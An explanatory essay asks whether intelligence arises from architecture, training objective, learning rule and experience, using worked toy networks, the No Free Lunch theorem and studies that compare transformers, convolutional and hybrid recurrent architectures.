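# Is intelligence a recipe of architecture, training objective and experience?

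## What does it mean to call intelligence a recipe?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system gets its abilities from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, as older programs did. Engineers built the large language models behind today's chatbots this way. They chose a network, gave it an objective, which is a quantity to improve, and trained it on a great deal of text. The models learned grammar, arithmetic and programming without anyone writing in the rules. Some researchers conclude that general intelligence results when a suitable network trains on a suitable objective with enough of the right experience. Others think this leaves something out, such as knowledge of objects and people that infants seem to have from the start, machinery for handling symbols, or rewards that evolution shaped over millions of years.

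The disagreement is much older than computers. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) traces it to Plato, who argued that a slave boy with no schooling already had knowledge of geometry, and to John Locke, who likened the mind at birth to white paper and held that all its knowledge comes from experience. In the twentieth century, Noam Chomsky took Plato's side about language, arguing that children could not learn it as they do without an inborn device for acquiring it. Hardly anyone now holds either position in its pure form. Believers in inborn structure agree that children learn, and Marcus points out that much of what they take to be inborn is mechanisms for learning. The current dispute is over how much structure, and what kind, has to be in place before learning starts. This is easier to study in artificial networks than in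 children, because the people who built the networks recorded everything that went into them.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A unit adds up the signals that reach it, usually puts the total through a fixed non-linear function, and sends the result on. Large language models have billions of weights or more. The smallest possible network has one weight, w. It takes an input k and outputs w × k, and it can learn only by changing w.

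Suppose this network has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Its training data are four pairs of a position and its number, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8). If w starts at 0, the network outputs 0 at every position, so the errors are 2, 4, 6 and 8. A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is over its data. If the loss is the average of the squared errors, it is (4 + 16 + 36 + 64) / 4 = 30.

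Learning means changing w so that the loss falls. The gradient, found by calculus, is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For these data it is 15 × (w − 2). At w = 0 that is −30, so the loss falls steeply as w increases. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and the loss drops from 30 to 1.875. A second step takes w to 1.875 and a third to about 1.97. Each step closes three quarters of the remaining gap to 2. Training a large network applies the same procedure to billions of weights at once.

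Position 5 was not in the training data, but the network outputs 5w for it, which is very nearly 10. Giving correct outputs for inputs outside the training data is called generalisation, and a network without it can only reproduce the examples it has stored.

The next number doesn't have to be 10, though. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this same sequence to show that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58. The one-weight network cannot learn this polynomial, because w × k is always a straight line through zero. That restriction is an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Every learner has one. The No Free Lunch theorem, from the 1990s, shows that no learning algorithm beats the rest when performance is averaged over every possible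 problem, so a learner does well on some problems because its assumptions suit them.

A second network differs from the first only in its architecture. It has five inputs instead of one, and each input switches on only for its own position and has its own weight. Training takes the first four weights to 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the loss goes to zero, as before. But the fifth weight never changes, because its input is never on during training. The network therefore fits its data perfectly without learning anything about the sequence, and its answer for position 5 is whatever value the fifth weight started with, such as 0.

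If the last of the one-weight network's four training examples contains a misprint, 16 where 8 should be, the loss is lowest at w = 3.07. This error throws off every answer the network gives. For position 5, it now predicts about 15.3.

If we keep the misprint but change the objective from the average squared error to the average size of the errors, the lowest loss is at w = 2 again and the prediction returns to 10. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, so the best weight under the squared loss is a compromise between the misprint and the three good examples. Without squaring, the good examples outweigh the misprint.

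People usually name architecture, objective and data as the ingredients, but the example also depends on two others. One is the learning rule, the procedure that turns the objective into weight changes. If the step size rises from 0.05 to 0.15, w goes from 0 to 4.5, then to −1.1, then to 5.9, moving further from 2 each time. The network fails to learn, even though its architecture, loss and data are the same. The other ingredient is the compute budget. If training stops after a single step at the original step size, the prediction for position 5 is 7.5 instead of 10.

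With one weight and one lowest point, the starting weight and the learning rule hardly affect the result, since any rule that works will end up at w = 2 if it runs for long enough. In a large network, many settings of the weights give an equally low loss but different outputs for new inputs, as the straight line and the polynomial do at position 5. The starting weights and the learning rule then help decide which of these settings training reaches, so part of how the network handles new inputs comes from them and not from the data.

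### Published lists of ingredients

Researchers have drawn up this list several times, and their versions differ. In *A Deep Learning Framework for Neuroscience* (2019), Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues name three components that the designer of an artificial network specifies: objective functions, learning rules and architectures. They urge neuroscientists to describe the brain in the same terms. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 article on altered states of consciousness that draws on the same research programme, adds training data as a fourth component.

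Marcus writes the list as a formula, cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate representational formats, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. "Innate" covers whatever a programmer or evolution builds in. A true blank slate would set k and r to zero and keep a to a bare minimum, such as an operation that adjusts weights in response to reinforcement. The formula helps reveal choices that a programmer can make quickly and then forget. In the sequence example, the one-weight network and the five-input network have the same algorithm, no innate knowledge and the same experience, but they differ in r. The first receives the position as a quantity and the second receives it as a label. That choice alone accounts for the difference between 10 and 0. Marcus argues from older mathematical results that neither a nor r can ever be zero.

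That formula has no separate letter for the training objective, which has to be part of a. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the objective much more prominence. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone lists architecture, learning algorithm, initialisation (the weights before training) and cost functions (another name for losses and rewards), and suspects that the field has neglected cost functions. The idea goes back at least to *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016), which proposed that the brain has many cost functions that differ between areas and change over development.

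Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote a quite different list in 2017. He told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that his document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", listed seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of that data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items about keeping the numbers stable during training.

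| Ingredient | Richards and colleagues | Marcus | Marblestone, to Patel | Amodei, to Patel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | architectures | representational formats, some algorithms | architecture | none |
| Training objective | objective functions | inside algorithms | cost functions | an objective that scales |
| Learning rule | learning rules | algorithms | learning algorithm | numerical stability only |
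| Starting knowledge | none | innate knowledge | initialisation | none |
| Experience | none | experience | none | quantity, quality and breadth of data |
| Compute | none | none | none | raw compute, length of training |

The two lists leave out different things. Someone who wants to explain a brain can take its upbringing and energy supply as given and ask about the wiring. Amodei's list omits architecture, which is a bet that among networks that train stably, the choice of wiring matters much less than how much compute and data go through it. Two people could therefore agree about every experiment and still mean different things by "the recipe", if one starts from the three designed components and the other from the blob of compute.

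### A recipe for what?

Intelligence also needs a definition. Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their set-up, the agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. One of their examples is a game with two coins. Before each toss, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a more intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess. Because the environment supplies the reward, the same agent can face this game, then chess, then a maze, without anyone explaining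 the aim in words.

The formal version in *Universal Intelligence* is a weighted sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about a millionth. Simple environments therefore dominate the total, and an agent does well on average if it bets on simple explanations. The same habit leads people to answer 10 rather than 58.

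Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores poorly on Υ. It gets nearly all the available reward in chess but almost none elsewhere, and chess has a tiny weight because it is a fairly complex environment. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations, and picks the best-looking action nine times in ten, scores higher. No computer can calculate K exactly, so we can only approximate Υ for a real system. For the argument about recipes, the most useful property of Υ is that it places no conditions on what happens inside the agent, so it applies equally to a trained network, a hand-written program and a person.

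This definition also doesn't depend on where the agent's abilities came from. A slow learner loses reward while it learns, but there is no penalty for abilities the agent has from the start, whether they came from evolution, a programmer or a trillion words of text. A rival definition does take that head start into account. On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and practice, over a stated range of tasks and with allowance for how far those tasks differ from the practice. If a program plays a game superbly after a billion rounds, and a player with the same starting knowledge gets as good in ten, the two are equally skilled but the player is more intelligent.

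The answer depends on which of these definitions we use. A model that has read far more than any person could, and can then do most of what people do, succeeds by Legg and Hutter's standard but may be a mediocre learner by the standard of efficiency.

### Three claims and what would refute them

The weakest version of the recipe idea is the descriptive claim that a trained system's abilities can be traced to its architecture, objective, experience and learning rule. For software this is close to true by construction, because running the same code on the same data from the same starting weights produces the same network, apart from differences caused by hardware. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that particular abilities trace to particular ingredients, so that someone who changes an ingredient can predict what will change in the result, as with the five-input network above.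 It would count against this stronger claim if an ability appeared in some training runs but not in others that differed only in their random starting weights. Applied to brains, the claim risks becoming empty, because no discovery about infants could contradict it if every inborn ability counts as "architecture".

The simple-recipe claim is stronger, because it holds that general intelligence needs only simple, general-purpose ingredients and little built-in knowledge. Refuting it would require showing that learners without some specific component, such as an inborn concept of an object or a mechanism for manipulating symbols, stop improving on some important kind of problem however much data and compute they get, while learners with the component keep improving. Showing that built-in knowledge gives a learner a head start would not be enough, because the claim's defenders already accept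 that.

The current-recipe claim holds that the ingredients already in use will be enough, given more scale and ordinary refinement. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, makes this claim in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He names transformers (the architecture of nearly all large language models), scaled-up pre-training (the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text) and reasoning, and thinks the fundamentals for the next decade and more are in place. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the 2017 hypothesis still stood. By then, reinforcement learning, in which a model earns reward for reaching a goal, was improving with scale as steadily as pre-training had.

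Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, disagrees. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this gap is fundamental. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what AI can do, a prediction that can be checked. The current-recipe claim would fail if some ability that general intelligence requires did not improve through several rounds of scaling and then appeared when somebody added a new kind of ingredient.

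Unless people state in advance what would count as a new ingredient, defenders of the claim can call any invention "ordinary refinement" after the fact. Training models to reason is the obvious test case. McGrew counts it among the ingredients now in place, and Amodei can say that a goal-directed objective was on the list in 2017. A sceptic can say that scaled pre-training fell short and that reasoning was the new ingredient.

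Someone can also accept the simple-recipe claim and doubt the current-recipe claim. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who wrote the best-known argument for simple methods, is sceptical about language models. Patel put a version of that scepticism to Amodei, though he was unsure Sutton would word it this way. On this version, a system with the real core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei declined to speak for other companies but replied that Anthropic's goal is not to teach a model every possible skill. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and generalised poorly. Later models generalised better because their data was broad, and Amodei expects broad practice environments to have the same effect.

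### The case for a simple recipe

The best-known argument comes from a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argues that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan each project as though the amount available were fixed. If it were fixed, the way to do better would be to build in what people know about the problem. This approach works and is satisfying, but in the long run it levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes it.

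Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Go followed twenty years later, through search and learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical models that did more computing beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. In computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so designers should stop trying to write them down and build in only "meta-methods" that can find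 them.

This is hard to dispute as history, but it is weaker as a claim about intelligence. All four cases are tasks with a clear score, where it is easy to tell which method is winning. The argument also depends on the falling price of computation, which makes it advice about how to spend a research career. Brains did not benefit from any such fall, so the essay does not show that evolution took the simple route.

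The universal learning hypothesis, which dates from 2015, holds that people learn all their significant mental algorithms. Only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are inborn, somewhat like the basic routines a computer has before anyone installs software. The opposing view, evolved modularity, holds that the mind is a collection of specialised, largely inborn mechanisms, which learning only adjusts. The argument for the universal learning hypothesis rests on the limits of the genome rather than on abundant computation. A genome can hold only so much information, most of which is needed to build cells and organs, and evolution finds short solutions far more easily than long ones. On this argument, evolution is more likely to produce a compact learning algorithm that fills a large cortex than many separate mechanisms. Proponents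 admit that this is difficult to quantify, and that inborn knowledge can always be hidden in the initial architecture. But they are committed to a quantitative claim that evidence could show to be wrong, which is that the inborn part is very small, in bits, compared with what a person ends up learning.

The essayist Gwern goes furthest in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggesting that the question is largely settled and that "intelligence is sufficient compute applied to search over programs". A network with a particular setting of its weights is a program, since it turns inputs into outputs by fixed steps. Training searches the possible settings for one that predicts well or earns reward. On hard problems the best program is long, so finding it takes a lot of compute. On this account, architecture, training objective and experience matter mainly because they affect how fast the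 search goes.

Gwern also acknowledges that the account leaves several things unexplained. Networks need far more data than people do. Changes to an image that are too small to bother a person still fool them. They can memorise a page of text after one reading, which almost nobody can do, but they also make mistakes that people would rarely make. Gwern thinks the account is right but too general to explain any of this. A defender of inborn structure could read the same list as a description of what the simple recipe lacks.

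The two camps even claim the same evidence. Sutton cites Go as a case where search and learning beat human knowledge. Marcus points out how much programmers built into AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the Go programs that the AI company DeepMind presented as starting from a blank slate. Both were given the rules of the game, the layout of the board and tree search, a procedure for searching through sequences of moves. AlphaGo Zero also had a routine for exploiting the rotations and reflections of a Go board, which DeepMind left out when AlphaZero played chess because it would have done harm there. Both sides accept that these things were built in, but they disagree about whether tree search is knowledge or a general method. They have the same disagreement about convolution, a way of wiring a network so that a pattern it learns in one part of an image or a board counts everywhere else. Sutton mentions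 convolution in passing as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still build in, while Marcus considers it the innate assumption that made deep learning work.

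## What does the architecture contribute?

Convolution is an assumption about images that a designer builds into a network before training starts. A learner without any such assumptions could not generalise at all, as a small table is enough to prove.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the point with bowls of oatmeal. A smaller version of their example has four kinds of bowl, each hot or cold and bright or dull in colour. Each kind is either always tasty (T) or never tasty (N), so there are 16 ways to label the four. A learner tastes the two bright bowls and has to predict the two dull ones. Suppose it assumes that temperature determines taste, so it gives each dull bowl the label of the bright bowl at the same temperature. The table counts its mistakes under all 16 labellings, with the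 hot bowl first in each pair.

| Bright bowls, already tasted | Dull bowls are T, T | T, N | N, T | N, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, T | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| T, N | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| N, T | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| N, N | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner makes 16 mistakes in 32 predictions, the same number as guessing by coin toss would make on average. A learner that always predicts the opposite also makes 16. No rule can do better or worse, because each row contains all four ways of labelling the dull bowls. Any pair of predictions is right about both bowls in one of the four labellings, about one bowl in two of them, and about neither in the last. Tasting a third bowl doesn't help, since the fourth is tasty in half of the labellings that remain.

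The table is a small case of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for cases outside the training data, like the dull bowls here. Researchers often hold back some of their data and keep whichever method predicts it best. Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping the method that predicts that data worst would work just as well.

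The theorem does not make all methods equal in practice. Wolpert treats its equal weighting of all problems as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the problems learners meet. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since it means that the cases already seen carry no information about the others. They still accept that every learner has an inductive bias, and they point out that many standard methods make this bias explicit by taking two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. In a neural network, the architecture supplies the candidate rules.

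### One assumption for many problems

General intelligence may not need separate assumptions for each kind of problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one assumption can serve many domains, because real data have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce them. Random data almost never have this property. For a string of random bits, the chance that a program at least ten bits shorter can produce it is at most 1 in 512. Almost all the problems in the no-free-lunch average therefore have no pattern to find.

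To test real data for structure, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method stores the true label in fewer bits the higher the probability the classifier gave it. With ten classes, storing a label without a classifier takes 3.3 bits. If the coded labels and the classifier together take up less space than the plain labels, the labels must have some structure. They took up less space for most of the tables of data the team tried and for two standard collections of small photographs.

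They also tested whether a network built for one domain has a bias that is useful in another. They took tables of data such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, arranged the columns like pixels, and trained convolutional networks designed for images on them. The networks still generalised, and a mathematical bound based on how much the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences from short formulas than to those from longer ones. Untrained GPT networks with random weights showed the same preference.

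Wolpert objects that arguments of this type, which try to refute the theorem with algorithmic complexity, simply assume a particular distribution of problems under which some algorithms do better. He is right as a matter of logic, and no number of compressible datasets can prove that the next one will be compressible. But the simple-recipe claim only needs the assumption to fit the world we live in, and there is good evidence that it does. The bigger difficulty is that a bias towards simplicity leaves a lot undecided, since two networks can share it and still need very different amounts of data for the same task.

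### What connections assume about images

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers for each pixel, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose the next layer has ten units at each pixel position, or 10,240 in total. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input, so the layer needs 3,072 × 10,240 = 31,457,280 weights. Each unit also has one adjustable offset, which brings the total to 31,467,520 parameters.

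In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only the 3 × 3 patch of pixels around its position, which contains 27 numbers. The ten units at one position have different weights, but each shares its weights with its counterparts at every other position. The whole layer therefore has 10 × 27 weights and ten offsets, or 280 parameters.

The small patch builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and the shared weights build in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The fully connected layer can compute everything that the convolutional layer can by setting most of its weights to zero and making the right ones equal, but it has to learn to do this from examples. If ears appeared only in the top left of its training images, the layer has learned nothing about ears in the bottom right, because different weights handle that part of the image.

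*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) proves that, on a task constructed for the purpose, a convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples however large the input is, while the number a fully connected network needs grows at least as fast as the square of the input size.

The advantage of a well-chosen built-in assumption shrinks with more data. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared image networks by how well their internal activity matched recordings from primate visual systems. Fully convolutional networks matched well even before training. Networks with weaker built-in assumptions, including vision transformers, needed more images to catch up, but most of the difference disappeared with enough training.

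### What attention allows

Until 2017, most networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers called its state. At each token it computes a new state from the old state and the token, so the state has to hold any earlier information used later. Suppose a text lists 200 people with their phone numbers and ends with a question about one of the numbers. The network has to fit all 200 entries into its state because the question comes last. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, traces the weakness of fixed-state models to this need to compress earlier text before the later text arrives.

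A transformer keeps the tokens separate and uses attention to retrieve what it needs. Each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it then takes three steps:

1. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, which gives each earlier token a score.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.
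3. It adds up the values of the earlier tokens in those proportions.

With attention, if the query for a name matches the key for the right phone number, that number comes through almost undiluted, however far back it was. A recurrent network would have to carry the number through an update at every token in between. Attention also builds in far fewer assumptions than convolution, because it lets every token draw on every earlier one and leaves the choice of which connections matter to training.

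Attention also speeds up training. A transformer can process every position in a training text at the same time, because the whole text is available from the start. A traditional recurrent network has to finish token 999 before it can start on token 1,000, which leaves much of a modern chip idle.

The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, and a text of 10,000 has about 50 million. Memory use also grows. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that a standard attention layer stores 512 mebibytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while their recurrent layer stores about 1. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) suggests that transformers may train efficiently because they don't compress the past. In its experiments, recurrent models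 with smaller memories could reach the same performance if they were trained with more compute, so learning to compress seems to take extra training compute.

### What attention cannot do in one pass

In the shell game, someone shuffles cups and you have to say where the ball is. A recurrent network can track the ball by updating its state after each swap. Attention has more trouble, because a weighted average over all the swaps is not fully sensitive to their order. Each layer could carry out one swap, but then a longer game would need a deeper network. Theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the five-cup game at every length, assuming the standard conjecture that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

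Some newer recurrent layers can do this and still train in parallel. They update the state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding to the result, and a chip can combine many such steps at once. Whether they can follow the cups depends on a small detail of the matrix. Merrill and colleagues use a layer called Gated DeltaNet. In a simplified case with two stored numbers, the original version of this layer can replace both with their average, so 3 and 7 become 5 and 5 and the network can no longer tell which was which. Doubling one term in the formula lets the layer swap them instead, giving 7 and 3.

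Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on short programs that repeatedly swap the values of five variables. With the doubled term, the recurrent network was almost perfectly accurate at every program length they tried. Without it, accuracy fell to 21% after 64 updates, about the same as guessing. The transformer's accuracy also fell quickly as the programs got longer.

The second task was to look up one entry in a long list of zeros and ones. The transformer was nearly perfect, but the recurrent network's accuracy was only 68% with 128 entries. A third task combined the two. The program shuffled five pointers to positions in a list, and the network then had to give the entry at the position one of the pointers indicated. The transformer and the recurrent network both got worse as the task grew, while a hybrid with recurrent and attention layers remained essentially perfect. Its recurrent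 layers can track where the pointer ended up, and its attention layers can fetch the entry. When the researchers removed the doubled term from the hybrid, its accuracy on the longest programs dropped to 57%.

The theory predicted which abilities would get worse if one term in the architecture changed, and the experiment confirmed the prediction. This strongly supports the descriptive claim that a system's abilities can be traced to particular ingredients.

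### Wiring that works without trained weights

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, took the opposite approach and tried to rely on architecture alone. They gave every connection the same weight and searched for wiring that would work with almost any value of that weight. The search started with very sparse networks and tested each one with six weight values between −2 and 2. It favoured networks with high average scores and few connections. It then changed the best ones by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing the function a unit applies to its input, and tested the results.

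One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. With a random shared weight, the best wiring scored 515 on average, while an ordinary network scored 7. With the best shared weight, the scores were 723 and 8. When the researchers trained every weight separately, the difference nearly vanished, with scores of 932 and 918. The method also found a network that recognised 92% of handwritten digits with a single weight value. That is about as good as a simple classifier with thousands of trained weights, though a small convolutional network reaches 99%.

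The successful networks were small enough to understand. In the pole controller, connections that reverse the sign of the cart's position push the cart back towards the centre whichever way it drifts, and this works for large and small weights alike. But the connections need to share the same weight. When each had a different random weight, the score fell to 57. Gaier and Ha had originally hoped to find networks that could work with different random weights, and at one point thought they had, but a bug had set all the weights to the same random number.

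A great deal of experience went into the pole controller's wiring, because the search tested 192 networks on the task in each of 1,024 generations. These results therefore don't show that architecture can replace learning. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a related method that starts with a standard architecture and random weights, never changes the weights, and learns only which connections to keep. Since removing a connection is the same as setting its weight to zero, whether a missing connection counts as architecture or learned content depends on when it was removed. Similarly, evolution can build into an animal's wiring what a machine would have to learn from data.

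### How different architectures scale

An architecture that works well in a small network may not work well in a large one. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 language models with ten architectures and between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They measured how steeply each architecture's text prediction improved with computation. The ordinary transformer had the highest slope, 0.54. A convolutional design had 0.32, and the Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that needs less computation, had 0.25. ALBERT, which saves parameters by using the same weights in every layer, had 0.08.

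The ranking at one size might therefore not hold at another. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, beat the ordinary transformer 57.1 to 56.9 on the SuperGLUE language benchmark at the smallest size. At the largest size, it lost 78.3 to 81.5.

Architecture also affected how well models did on language tasks when they predicted text equally well. A convolutional model with 741 million parameters predicted text almost exactly as well as a transformer with 223 million, but after both were trained further on language tasks, the convolutional model scored 65.6 on SuperGLUE and the transformer scored 74.0. Tay and colleagues explain that these tasks generally require relating different parts of the input, which convolutions are poorly equipped to do. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other architectures, because the training set-up for all the models closely followed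 an established one for transformers.

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out how much architecture contributed to this progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the innovations on small models. They could account for less than a factor of ten. Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two, and they saved less in combination than the separate results implied.

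The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Most innovations save the same fraction of computation at every scale, but the saving from transformers grows with scale because they changed how quickly performance improves with computation. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, a typical amount of computation for 2023, the saving is 352-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total saving of 3,360-fold. Because the individual savings multiply, the team compares them on a logarithmic scale, where the move to transformers makes up 72% of the total. A better balance between model size and quantity of data contributed another factor of 3.7.

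The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. In the same analysis, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The series stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same scale throughout.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of computation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. But when they varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by a quarter in either direction, the move to transformers and the rebalancing together still explained most of the gain.

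Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of recent progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) reports a direct test of this. Patel and a collaborator trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. All the recipes came after the move to transformers, so the result fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later architectural changes had modest effects. The podcast also warns against dismissing the work on models, much of which aimed to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that experiments with small models cannot measure.

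### Recurrent layers return

The Olmo Hybrid project is the most informative recent comparison of transformers with hybrids. Merrill and colleagues started from Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. After a second stage of training on selected data, it was ahead in all the main areas, including mathematics and code. On tests the developers had set aside, it scored 43.1 to the transformer's 36.6 on a harder version of MMLU but did no better at programming.

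There were some small differences in how the team trained the two large models, so they also trained transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids under identical conditions, with up to about a billion parameters. They then fitted the results with a standard formula:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The exponents α and β describe how fast the loss falls as the model and the data grow, and the coefficients A and B set how large those terms are. The exponents did not clearly differ between architectures, but B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With β at about 0.22, this 12% difference means that the hybrid can reach the same data term with about 1.8 times fewer tokens. So the hybrid seems to gain a constant factor, whereas in Gundlach and colleagues'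 experiments the transformer's advantage over LSTMs kept growing. The benefit at larger scales is still uncertain, because at 10²² operations the range of plausible differences in loss includes zero.

It is less clear why following swaps should help a model answer exam questions. Merrill and colleagues propose that predicting text involves very many small tasks, and that an architecture that can express more of them will learn more from the same data. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) points out that the usual test tasks have a small, fixed set of things to track, while in real text and code the set keeps growing.

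The type of recurrent layer seems to matter less. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) tried several types in a hybrid with 3 billion parameters, and average benchmark scores ranged only from 58.1% to 59.7%. *ParaRNN* (2025) trained variants of the LSTM with a parallel method. At sizes up to 7 billion parameters, they were competitive with transformers, and the differences stayed about the same as the models grew. This suggests that the LSTMs in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments scaled badly because of their design, a single layer in the style of the early 2010s, rather than because they were recurrent.

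AI companies have not settled on one design. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, while MiniMax kept full attention in its M2.5 model for reliability. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi K3, a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters, includes similar recurrent layers. Raschka's *Hybrid attention* explains that the recurrent layers handle most of the sequence efficiently, while the occasional attention layers give access to individual tokens.

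### A limit or a cost?

Some architectures cannot compute certain things, but these limits are narrower than they seem. The shell-game result applies to a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can record where the cups are after each swap and continue from there. Theorists have shown that transformers can in principle carry out any computation this way. A model that reasons in writing can therefore overcome the limit by generating extra tokens.

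An architecture can also be limited by the resources it needs. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the original transformer could in principle handle text of any length, but that its memory demands made long texts impractical. Later versions of attention needed less memory, which made it practical for a model to read a whole book.

On this evidence, architecture mainly determines how much data and computation learning takes. It has other effects too, since the convolutional model that matched a transformer's predictions did worse on language tasks. Amodei left architecture out of his list of what matters. That looks reasonable for choices among good modern designs, but not for the choice between an LSTM and a transformer in 2017. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computation used for notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold saving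 equals about four years of growth.

The hybrids don't yet threaten the current-recipe claim, since a saving of less than a factor of two is easy to count as ordinary refinement. An architecture that improved faster with scale would be a more serious challenge. It might also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it could look unremarkable, or even worse than existing architectures, in the small experiments researchers use to decide what to scale up.

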